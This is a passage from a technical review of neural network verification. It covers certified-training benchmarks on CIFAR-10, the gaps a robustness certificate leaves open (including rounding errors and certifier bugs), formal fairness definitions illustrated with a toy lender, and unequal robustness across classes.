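| MTL-IBP, as trained for the 2026 verification competition | 57.19% | 35.49% | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | 67.72% | 56.94% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, mixing an adversarial attack into training raised certified accuracy by about ten percentage points and clean accuracy by up to sixteen. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy but barely changed certified accuracy.

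The MTL-IBP networks in Ladner and colleagues' competition report beat AD-CERT on both measures at 2/255, although MTL-IBP is the older method. Careful tuning may explain this. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave each of four methods 300 training runs per task with automatically chosen settings. Older methods did much better than in their published results, and at 8/255 newer methods improved only marginally on the first interval training.

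They also checked the common practice in this field of tuning settings on the same test images that produce the reported score. Tuning on separate images instead gave worse results for every method, so differences of half a point between published methods mean very little.

SortNet's lead at 8/255 is too large to dismiss in this way. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced SortNet as a network that limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes, measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Each unit shifts its inputs, applies a simple function such as the absolute value, sorts the results by size, and takes a weighted sum in which the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. If no input moves by more than ε, no sorted value does either, and neither does the sum. This holds through any number of layers, so each final score also moves by at most ε. The prediction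 therefore cannot change if the top score leads the next by more than 2ε, which is about 0.063 at 8/255.

The sorting matters because networks that limit their weights this way and use only ordinary activation functions cannot carry out some basic logical operations, even on two inputs. Sorting every unit's inputs is slow, so during training SortNet drops inputs at random and takes the largest one left. With suitable weights, the result equals the sorted sum on average.

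SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 is only 1.6 points below the AD-CERT teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack. But its clean accuracy is almost 19 points lower than the teacher's, and at 2/255 SortNet falls well behind the mixed methods.

### What size and data contribute

The RobustBench leader's 73.71% is almost 38 points above the AD-CERT student's certified accuracy. The AD-CERT teacher, which had no more data or capacity than the student, reached 41.99% under AutoAttack. About 32 of the 38 points are therefore between the leader and the teacher, which are both adversarially trained networks without a useful certificate. Only about 6 are between the teacher and the student.

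The leading network, a WideResNet-94-16, has 94 layers and is sixteen times as wide as the basic design. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images, while the seven-layer teacher and student were trained on the 50,000 standard training images.

The evidence does not show that certified training would close the gap with the same resources. De Palma cites evidence that extra generated images help networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, but greater width did not help the competition networks. At 8/255, a wider version of the MTL-IBP network gained half a point of clean accuracy and lost almost a point of certified accuracy.

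Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy, and papers on new defences rarely state by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at 8/255 with that of ordinary networks. The defended networks were on average 12.01 points below the best ordinary network, which reached 99.50%, and 7.59 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. More than half had no exact match and were compared with a similar design, but the average loss for the 41 exact matches was nearly the same, at 7.92 points. The ten most robust networks were closer to the best ordinary one, at 5.85 points below it.

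These averages come from many different networks, so they can't simply be added to the 20 points that the AD-CERT student lost, but they do show that the teacher's 73.55% is already a reduced figure. At this radius, making a network robust lowers its accuracy, and making that robustness provable lowers it further, by a larger amount.

### Three explanations for the cost of proof

One explanation is that current verifiers are too weak, and that with better ones researchers could train networks for robustness alone and certify them afterwards. This could well be true for the teacher, because a perfect verifier might certify up to 41.99% of the images. Networks that already have certified training would gain little from better verifiers at 8/255. A perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points to the AD-CERT student's score, and α,β-CROWN timed out on only 1.34% of test images for the competition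 network.

Verifiers matter more at 2/255, where the mixed methods put much less weight on the interval loss. α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58% of images at this radius, and on 14.33% for the wider network. The wider network's certified accuracy was almost six points lower, but the extra undecided images could account for the whole difference. Kaulen and colleagues still prefer networks that are quick to verify to longer time limits. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 did not change which settings performed best.

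A second explanation is that certified training restricts the network too much. Interval bounds are loose, so they can certify a network only if it is simpler than robustness requires. The 2/255 results strongly support this, because reducing the weight on the interval loss improved both clean and certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues found the same on TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset, until the weight became so small that proofs began to fail. The evidence is weaker at 8/255. AD-CERT needed α = 0.5, compared with 0.01 at 2/255, and easing the restriction improved clean accuracy but barely increased certified accuracy.

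The remaining possibility, that accuracy and provability conflict, is ruled out in principle but not in practice. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable with interval bounds can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, but the proof doesn't limit how large such a network must be or show that training could find it. In practice, all the ReLU methods in the table end up between 35% and 36% certified at 8/255, which looks like a ceiling, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks "may have fundamental limitations in this regime". SortNet's 40.39% shows that any such ceiling comes from the type of network or its training, not from the task. Still, no method in the table has come within 16 points of the teacher's clean accuracy at 8/255.

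## What a robustness certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one network, one input and one ball. Concluding from it that a whole system is secure takes at least five premises:

1. The attacker stays inside the ball.
2. The certified prediction is correct.
3. The proof describes the program that actually runs.
4. Certified accuracy on a test set carries over to new inputs, which arrive without labels.
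5. Publishing certificates does not help attackers.

Two position papers draw opposite conclusions from the gaps in this argument. In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that certifying robustness in ℓp norms, the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞, is still worthwhile. Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue that today's certificates may amount to "security theater", measures that look protective without protecting much.

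### Attacks from outside the ball

Shifting a picture one pixel to the right can change a pixel at a black-white edge by the full brightness range, about thirty times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A person would hardly notice the shift, but no certificate at 8/255 covers it. Rotations have the same effect. Physical attacks are not confined to this limit either. Mangal and colleagues list eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and stickers that make a model misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

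Researchers can certify robustness to some of these changes by describing them differently. A rotation changes thousands of pixel values but has only one parameter, the angle, so a verifier can try to prove that the label stays the same for every angle from −10° to 10°. The ball is then an interval of angles. For text and other sequences, some certificates cover every change up to a given edit distance, the number of symbols an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Mangal and colleagues count this in favour of ℓp research, because the same methods carry over. But each certificate covers only the changes it is defined for. A certificate for rotations of up to 10° doesn't cover a rotation of 11°, or a rotation of 5° with a little noise added.

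The ideal certificate would cover every change that preserves a picture's meaning. Mangal and colleagues think this is impossible because nobody can formally define when two pictures mean the same thing. A second network could check this, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate unsound.

They therefore defend robustness within the ℓp ball as a minimum requirement. If faint noise can fool a network, the network is unfit for security-critical work, whatever else it withstands. This is a good reason to reject networks that fail the test, but much less reason to trust those that pass, since, as Cullen and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one kind of change that the defender left uncovered.

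### Certified and wrong

A certified prediction can be wrong. A classifier that always answers "cat" would be certified on every CIFAR-10 image but right on 10% of them, since the dataset has ten equally common classes.

A useful network's certified predictions can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports that 46.12% of a CIFAR-10 network's predictions were certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, but only 35.95% of the test images were both certified and correctly classified. More than one in five certified predictions were therefore wrong. For the far more accurate MNIST network, fewer than one in 250 were wrong.

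An input can receive a certificate even after an attacker has changed it. The two-unit network from earlier classifies (0.5, 0.2) as "cat" with a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.2. If an attacker moves the input to (0.5, −0.3), the score for "cat" falls to 0.2 and the score for "dog" rises to 0.8. The network then classifies the input as "dog" with a margin of 0.6 and a certified radius of 0.3, which is larger than the original input's radius.

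Mangal and colleagues prove that an input with a certificate of radius ε is not an adversarial example if the attacker moved it by at most ε. The original input then lies inside the certified ball around the input that the system received, so the network gives both the same class. The theorem doesn't apply to the example, because the attacker moved the input by 0.5 and the certified radius is only 0.3.

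Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee when the attacker is known to stay within ε. They object that, in a deployed system, the certificate can't be used to check whether the attacker did. Even when the guarantee applies, it means only that the network would have given the same answer without the attack, and that answer may have been wrong.

Sometimes it isn't clear which label is right for an altered image. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined whether counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN were real mistakes. In one, an altered "0" also looked like a "6", and the network labeled it "6". They used a vote among other networks as a stand-in for a human expert, then checked the results by hand for two networks. By their hand counts, 79 of 695 counterexamples on MNIST (11%) and 35 of 615 on CIFAR-10 (6%) were not real errors. (The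 paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match its counts.) On such images, verifiers are too strict, and so is the RobustBench leaderboard.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers prove a property of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. Because of this rounding, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images the computer processes at once. Verifiers also round their own calculations.

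*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a robustness proof. Jia and Rinard took test images that the exact verifier built by Tjeng and colleagues had certified as robust, and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just prove it robust. Somewhere in the ball around such an image, the margin is barely above zero, so a rounding error can push it below. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five common ways of running the network, and found an adversarial example inside the certified ball in 82 of the 320 cases.

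The looser method CROWN did better. It certified none of the dimmed MNIST images, because the slack in its bounds covered the rounding error. But Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN produce a false certificate with a network they had built for the purpose.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than one claims, say 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, does not guarantee the claim, since some networks magnify rounding errors far more than others. A verifier can instead round every bound outwards, so that the true value always lies between the bounds, but this requires knowing how the deployed program does its arithmetic. One can also restrict the network to coarse steps, so that its results can be rounded back to exact values.

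Even careful outward rounding may not be enough. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that bounds computed for one order of addition can fail to contain the result of adding the same numbers in another order. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. One classified 98.11% of MNIST digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the verifiers they tested reliably detected such networks. Szász and colleagues think a practical remedy will require strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed precision and order of operations.

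Rounding errors can make a robustness certificate false, and the risk is greater if the network's maker may have designed it to magnify those errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates on three ordinary networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The search found them only at radii of about two millionths or less, and found none for any test image at the radii researchers normally use. Murray then altered the networks' parameters to magnify rounding errors without changing the certificates. Accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points, and the search found 24 false certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued).

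*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images. Murray explains that rounding had made those radii slightly too large, and that the examples lay in the excess. An ordinary image certified by a comfortable margin is therefore fairly safe from rounding errors, but they remain a risk when the network comes from an untrusted source.

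### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also makes it harder to refute a proof. Earlier VNN-COMP rules let counterexamples violate the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because an input slightly outside the ball could count as a counterexample even though the network was robust everywhere inside it. The judges might then have to accept both a proof and its refutation.

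In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the stated limits. They ran the network on each one themselves, using a fixed version of the software. If the output clearly violated the property, the counterexample was correct and refuted any competing proof. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still got full points, but the counterexample could not refute a competing proof.

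Suppose a verifier submits a picture of a cat that it reports the network labels "dog", but in the organisers' run "cat" leads by 0.00005. The counterexample may be real and have produced slightly different scores on another machine, so the verifier keeps its points. So does a rival that reported a proof of robustness. Ladner and colleagues describe this rule as a compromise, since rounding also affects the organisers' run. It makes the verdicts reproducible, but a borderline counterexample might get a different verdict on another computer.

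### Proving the certifier correct

A certifier is a program and can have bugs. Tobler and colleagues found several in the certifier that Leino and colleagues released. In one test, it gave an ordinary MNIST network with no robustness training a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, because it had badly underestimated the network's Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits, all of them certified. Another bug certified any input that gave every class the same score, at any radius.

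They then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. The certifier issues Lipschitz certificates and uses exact fractions to avoid rounding in its own calculations. This made computing the Lipschitz constants slow, taking 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but each certificate after that took about 8 milliseconds. The verified program certified 0.30 percentage points fewer images than the unverified one on CIFAR-10, and the gap was smaller on the other two datasets.

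The specification still describes a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Murray, one of the three authors, later used this gap to produce the false certificates described above, and proposed a stricter test. If K limits how fast a margin m can change, the usual test is m > Kε. The new test is

$$m > K\varepsilon + E,$$

where E is a limit on how far rounding can move the margin, both at the input itself and anywhere else in the ball. A larger K could not do this job, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

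The stricter test rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. In 32-bit arithmetic, it lowered the certified share only slightly on MNIST, from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, but using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 32.95%. In 64-bit arithmetic, the certified share did not fall. Murray also found a safe way to compute K without exact fractions, which cut the computation time from 19 hours to under 20 seconds.

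Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. *TorchLean* (2026) defines a network once in the proof assistant Lean, then uses that definition both to run the network and to check certificates about it. Its low-level arithmetic routines remain unverified. These projects leave less code to trust, but none yet verifies everything from the theorem to the hardware.

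### From the test set to the next input

Mangal and colleagues distinguish two uses of certification, measuring certified accuracy on a labelled test set and certifying new, unlabelled inputs, and give a separate theorem for each.

Certified accuracy, measured before deployment, gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy under attack on new inputs. This assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the test images, that images of different classes lie at least 2ε apart, and that the true label never changes within ε of an image. The bound is also subject to chance variation in the test set. With 10,000 images, a standard inequality puts the measured certified accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of its long-run value with at least 95% confidence.

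The assumptions are reasonable for benchmark data, apart from the ambiguous digits that Afzal and colleagues found, but they are harder to defend elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues point out that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have too little variety to represent the data that real systems receive. They add that a radius means little on its own, because a radius of 2 might include all the other images in one dataset and none in another.

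An average is not much help for a single new input, so the system can run the certifier on each input as it arrives, and abstain or call in a person when it cannot certify one. The theorem about attacked inputs then applies, provided the attacker moved the input by at most ε.

On ordinary images, a certificate is also evidence that the prediction is right. On the CIFAR-10 network that Tobler and colleagues tested, 78% of certified predictions were correct, compared with 40% of uncertified ones. But this is only a correlation on unaltered images. An attacker who can change an input by more than ε can look for inputs that are certified but wrong, like the "dog" at (0.5, −0.3).

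Mangal and colleagues concede that when a system checks every input, an attacker can deliberately make the check fail, so that the system keeps abstaining. The check also has to be fast. They consider smoothing and exact verification too slow and recommend Lipschitz certificates.

### Whether to publish certificates

An attacker who sees a certificate knows the distance from an input within which searching is pointless. Cullen and colleagues reported in 2024 that attackers can use this information to guide their search. They concluded that certificates might even make a system less secure, and that only people with trusted access to the model should see them.

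An attacker guided by certificates still can't find an adversarial example inside a valid certified ball, but can search outside it more efficiently. A white-box attacker can compute the certificates independently, so the advice to keep them private makes most sense for a company that lets outsiders query its model but doesn't share the parameters.

### What the two position papers disagree about

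Mangal and colleagues value robustness for reasons beyond security. They describe a network that has learned to recognise dogs by their tennis balls, and so labels a cat with a ball "dog". Adversarial examples reveal the same kind of fault, a reliance on patterns that people find meaningless. Larger models and more data have not removed the problem. Mangal and colleagues also cite studies that link ℓp robustness to easier interpretation and to better performance on new tasks. In studies of machines that steer by camera, more accurate perception allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole machine, and networks tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust.

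They argue that certification ends the contest between attackers and defenders, at least inside the certified ball. They also deny that it has to reduce accuracy, citing Leino's proof that an ideal function with exact Lipschitz certificates exists. They therefore want researchers to build certification into training instead of certifying finished networks, which could take up to five minutes per image even for a small network.

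They concede that the ideal function may be impractical to learn and that the practical effect of the whole field "remains unclear". Companies deploy models they know to be vulnerable, and few use certified defences.

Cullen and colleagues worry that a company using certification may believe its model is guaranteed against adversarial examples and see no need for other protection. But certified radii are often too small to rule out changes that nobody would notice. Papers seldom compare the time and memory that different methods need, so a company can't easily tell which would suit it. The code that researchers release is also rarely fit for a secure product. Cullen and colleagues want shared, carefully audited software like that available for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without exposing individuals.

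They also concede that a certificate that improves security only partly still improves it, that larger radii reduce the risk, and that basic research on certification is valuable. They accept that certificates might help to rank inputs by risk, but only as a rule of thumb.

The two papers hardly disagree about the mathematics, and their main conclusions are compatible, since certification can be worth researching and still not make today's products secure. They differ over whether a partial guarantee is a step towards security or a distraction from it, which depends on how people behave when they are given one. Cullen and colleagues argue mostly from differential privacy, where they see a risk that guarantees turn into advertising. They give no example of a company that dropped other defences because it had a certificate, but with so few certified systems in use, there may not be one yet.

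## How fairness properties resemble robustness and differ from it

A verifier can prove properties other than robustness if they are defined precisely. Fairness has several competing definitions, some of which apply to every pair of similar people, which is close to the form of a robustness certificate, while others compare averages between groups. A made-up lender with a one-line scoring rule is enough to show the differences.

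### A lender with a small bias

The lender gives each applicant the score

$$s(b, g) = b + 0.05\,g$$

and approves the loan if the score is at least 0.5. Here b is a base score from 0 to 1 that summarises income, savings and debts. The sensitive attribute g is 0 for members of one group and 1 for members of the other.

An applicant with b = 0.6 scores 0.60 or 0.65, depending on group, and gets the loan either way, so a check of this one applicant finds nothing wrong. An applicant with b = 0.47 scores 0.47 with g = 0 and 0.52 with g = 1, so group membership decides the outcome, as it does for everyone with a base score from 0.45 up to 0.5.

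### Comparing one person with another

Dependency fairness requires that changing only the sensitive attribute never changes the decision. If h is the decision and x stands for all the other features, then

$$\text{for all } x, a, a': \quad h(x, a) = h(x, a').$$

Urban, Christakis and colleagues call this property causal fairness in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), and *FairQuant* (2024) treats the two names as equivalent. The lender violates this property, and the two applicants with b = 0.47 are a counterexample. *FairQuant* also measures how fair a network is by the percentage of inputs with provably fair decisions. By that measure, the lender is fair for 95% of base scores.

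If the lender drops the term 0.05g, dependency fairness holds everywhere because the score no longer uses g, but other features can still act as proxies for g. Urban and colleagues give the example of a lender that never sees an applicant's race but uses the ZIP code as a proxy. Their definition lets an auditor mark the ZIP code as sensitive too and check whether changing it changes the decision.

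Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, let the decision be partly random, so that each person x has a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes. With D as a distance between distributions and d as the similarity metric, the requirement is

$$\text{for all } x, y: \quad D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y).$$

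For a yes-or-no decision, this means two people's chances of approval may differ by at most d(x, y). Some robustness certificates rely on the same Lipschitz condition, with Euclidean distance in place of the similarity metric d.

Suppose the similarity of two applicants depends only on the difference between their base scores. The lender then violates individual fairness even without g, because applicants with base scores of 0.499 and 0.501 are 0.002 apart but have approval chances of 0 and 1. Any sharp cut-off has this problem. A lottery that approves each applicant with probability b would satisfy the condition, though it would refuse one in ten applicants with b = 0.9.

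One way to avoid this is to apply the condition to the score instead of the decision. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) uses a version in which people within ε of each other must get outputs within Kε of each other. The lender's score without g meets this condition with K = 1, and only the cut-off causes the jump.

Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, keep definite decisions and give each feature i its own tolerance δᵢ:

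$$\text{for all } x, x' \text{ with } |x_i - x_i'| \le \delta_i \text{ for every } i: \quad h(x) = h(x').$$

Setting the tolerance to zero for every feature except the sensitive one gives dependency fairness. Allowing a positive tolerance for a continuous feature makes the requirement much stricter. With a tolerance of 0.01 on b, 100 steps link an applicant with b = 0 to one with b = 1. The decision can't change at any step, so the lender has to approve everyone or no one. For the same reason, no useful classifier can be locally robust at every input.

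### Comparing a person with a hypothetical self

A different sex or ethnicity might have changed much else in a person's life. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that gender influences job opportunities, so a person of another gender would probably not have had the same income. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore compare each person with the one he or she would have been. Their condition is

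$$P\big(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big)$$

for every outcome y and every possible value a′ of the sensitive attribute A. Ŷ is the decision, X the other features, and U the background factors that nobody observes. Checking the condition takes three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from what is known about the person.
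2. Set the sensitive attribute to its new value.
3. Work out how the other features, and then the decision, would change.

Suppose applicants have an underlying ability to repay, u, spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, but workplace discrimination cuts the base score of people with g = 1 by a fifth. Then b = u when g = 0, and b = 0.8u when g = 1. The lender that ignores g refuses an applicant with g = 1 and b = 0.44. Her u is 0.55, so with g = 0 her base score would have been 0.55 and she would have got the loan. The lender satisfies dependency fairness but not counterfactual fairness.

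The lender could satisfy both groups' counterfactuals by deciding on u itself, but it would need to know g, because recovering u means dividing the base score by 0.8 when g = 1. Kusner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a car insurer. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one ethnic group, who drive no worse than anyone else. A linear model that uses only the colour of the car is unfair to that group, but adding ethnicity to the model makes it counterfactually fair.

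The verdict depends on the causal model. Someone who believes g has no effect on b would leave the applicant's base score at 0.44 and find nothing wrong. The lender's records alone might fit both views.

### Comparing averages

In the example, b is uniform on [0, 1] in one group and on [0, 0.8] in the other. Without g, the lender approves 50% of the first group and 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of the second. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

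$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1).$$

Restoring the 0.05g term raises the second group's approval rate to 43.75% and halves the gap. With 0.1g instead, both rates are 50%, but group membership decides the outcome for everyone with a base score b from 0.4 up to 0.5. If the lender uses a cut-off on b alone, the rates are equal only when it approves everyone or no one.

*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, defines group fairness as giving the same prediction for every value of the sensitive feature, and equates this with statistical parity. The lender that ignores g has the first property but not the second, so the two are separate.

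Other group criteria compare error rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define equalized odds as

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1,$$

where Y is the true outcome, here 1 for an applicant who would repay. Equal opportunity is the weaker requirement that this hold for y = 1, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups.

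Suppose that applicants would repay exactly when b is at least 0.5. If the lender leaves g out of its score, it makes no errors and so satisfies equalized odds, even though its approval rates differ between the groups. If it adds 0.05g to the score, it still approves everyone who would repay, so equal opportunity holds. But it then approves 10% of the applicants with g = 1 who would default and none of those with g = 0, which violates equalized odds.

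Hardt and colleagues note that these criteria depend only on how often each combination of decision, group and true outcome occurs. If all three are yes-or-no quantities, there are eight combinations, and an auditor can estimate their frequencies from records without inspecting the network itself. The result depends on the population as well as the network. If base scores in the second group rose to match the first, the 12.5-point gap would disappear without any change to the lender.

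The table sorts the definitions by logical form. Counterfactual fairness assumes that g lowers b by a fifth, and the two error-rate criteria assume that b predicts repayment perfectly.

| Property | Logical form | Lender with 0.05g | Lender without g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at b = 0.6, radius 0.05 | For all inputs near x | Holds | Holds |
| Dependency fairness | For all pairs that differ only in g | Fails | Holds |
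| Individual fairness | For all pairs, according to their similarity | Fails | Fails |
| Counterfactual fairness | For every person and his or her hypothetical self | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic parity | On average over each group | Fails by 6.25 points | Fails by 12.5 points |
| Equalized odds | On average over each group, for each true outcome | Fails | Holds |
| Equal opportunity | On average over those who would repay | Holds | Holds |

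Individual fairness limits the gap between groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that under their Lipschitz condition, approval rates can differ by at most the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the two groups to look alike. In this example, someone with a base score of 0.8u would move 0.2u to reach u, and the average move is 0.1. The lottery approves 50% of one group and 40% of the other, so its gap equals the limit. The sharp cut-off exceeds the limit, which it can do because it violates the Lipschitz condition.

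### What changes when the property is fairness

A single norm suits images because every entry is a colour value on the same scale. A loan application mixes years, sums of money and categories such as marital status, so a separate tolerance for each feature makes more sense.

Similarity between people also needs a different justification from similarity between images. Researchers can test a radius of 8/255 by asking people whether they still see the same object. Choosing a similarity metric for people means deciding who should get the same treatment, which no such experiment can settle. Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to debate, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. They consider justifying access to a suitable metric one of the hardest parts of their approach.

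A robustness ball allows a small change to every entry at once, whereas switching g from 0 to 1 changes one entry across its whole range and leaves the others alone. An ℓ∞ ball that included this switch would need a radius of 1 and would contain every possible applicant. The lender could get a certificate for that ball only by giving everyone the same answer.

Fairness verifiers therefore compare only applicants who match on everything except g. If g is a yes-or-no attribute, one applicant can be checked by running the network twice, once for each value. Dependency fairness is hard to prove only when the claim covers all applicants.

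A counterexample to local robustness is a single altered input, because the verifier already has the original. A verifier has to find two people to refute a fairness property over the whole domain. Khedr and Shoukry call such a fairness property a hyperproperty, a term from software verification for a property that compares several runs of a program. Global robustness is also a hyperproperty. Demographic parity has no counterexample of either kind, because no single applicant or pair can show that two averages differ.

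Most of these definitions don't depend on the correct answer, and a model that refuses everyone satisfies even equalized odds. A fairness certificate, like a robustness certificate, therefore needs a measure of accuracy alongside it.

Robustness assumes an attacker who searches for failures, so even very rare ones matter. The lender's bias can cause harm without an attacker, and the amount of harm depends on how many people with base scores between 0.45 and 0.5 apply. If no real applicant fell in that range, the bias would hurt nobody, but a proof of dependency fairness over all base scores would still fail.

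Dwork and colleagues worry that the opponent may be the company making the decisions. It could satisfy demographic parity by deliberately choosing unqualified members of one group, and later cite their poor results to justify discrimination. A fairness condition on every pair of people makes this harder, because the company would have to treat similar members of both groups alike.

### Robust but unfair, fair but fragile

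Neither robustness nor dependency fairness implies the other. The original lender refuses an applicant with b = 0.47 and g = 0. Changing each number by up to 0.02 raises the score to at most 0.491, so the refusal is provably robust at that radius. However, switching g to 1 reverses it. The lender that ignores g satisfies dependency fairness everywhere, but raising b from 0.499 to 0.5 reverses its decision.

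Robustness can also differ between groups. At a radius of 0.1, the lender that ignores g can certify approvals for applicants with a base score of at least 0.6, who make up 40% of the first group and 25% of the second. If the lender sent every uncertified approval to a human for review, it would delay a fifth of the first group's approvals and a third of the second's.

### Adversarial training and the weakest classes

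Image classifiers have a similar imbalance between classes. The imbalance is not itself unfair when the classes are animals or objects, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, warn that a robustly trained face identification system might protect some ethnic communities less well than others. They trained the same CIFAR-10 network design with and without adversarial examples, then attacked both versions with twenty steps of PGD at 8/255. The table shows accuracy for four of the ten classes.

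| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

The adversarially trained network's average accuracy under attack was 43.6%, but its accuracy on cats was much lower. The ordinary network scored zero under attack on every class, so adversarial training helped all of them, but it helped cars almost four times as much as cats.

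Before adversarial training, the network already mislabelled cats about six times as often as cars, although Xu and colleagues call the differences in clean accuracy between classes negligible. Adversarial training roughly tripled both error rates, so the gap widened from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points while the ratio stayed about the same. The wider gap might therefore be a by-product of lower overall accuracy.

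Xu and colleagues use a simple model to argue that this possibility is only part of the explanation. In a one-dimensional version of the model, two classes are equally common. The easy class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off with the fewest errors, −0.34, misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

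If an attacker can move every point by 0.5, error at this cut-off rises more for the easy class, because its points are packed more tightly. The best cut-off under attack is therefore at −0.08, closer to the hard class. On unmodified points, this cut-off gives error rates of 2.8% for the easy class and 14.9% for the hard class. Average error barely changes, from 8.5% to 8.8%, but error rises for the hard class and falls for the easy class.

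Real networks fit this model only partly, since adversarial training raised the clean error of all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The model shows that robust training can widen a gap with little loss of average accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of the 28.7 points comes from this effect.

Training can reduce the imbalance. Xu and colleagues gave weak classes more weight and a larger radius, which cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%. Average error under attack also fell, from 56.4% to 52.7%, while average clean error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that another training method significantly improved results for cats and deer but slightly worsened them for some of the stronger classes.

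### Certified defences have the same problem

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern under randomized smoothing, with high error rates for cats and dogs and low ones for cars and ships. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured how the gap between classes changes with the noise level σ, using networks trained on noisy images. At σ = 0.12, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles correctly. At σ = 1.0, it labelled 22% of cats and 68% of ships correctly. At σ = 3.0, accuracy was 1.2% for the worst class and 41.0% for the best.

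Over the same range of noise, the average certified radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80. Someone who looked only at that average would see steady improvement.

Mohapatra and colleagues trace part of the problem to the shape of the region a classifier assigns to each class. Suppose a base classifier labels numbers between −1 and 1 "cat" and all others "dog". With σ = 1, it labels 68% of the noisy copies of 0 "cat", but just under 48% of the copies of 1, because noise moves more than half of them outside the region. The smoothed classifier therefore labels 1 "dog", and the region for "cat" shrinks. With σ = 1.5, even 0 has only 49.5% of its copies labelled "cat", so the smoothed classifier labels every number "dog".

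Bounded regions provably shrink in this way in higher dimensions too, though the regions of a real network may have more complicated shapes. The effect can be extreme when the base classifier was trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, smoothing such a network left more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes with zero accuracy. Training on noisy images helps a great deal, but the figures for cats show that it doesn't solve the problem.

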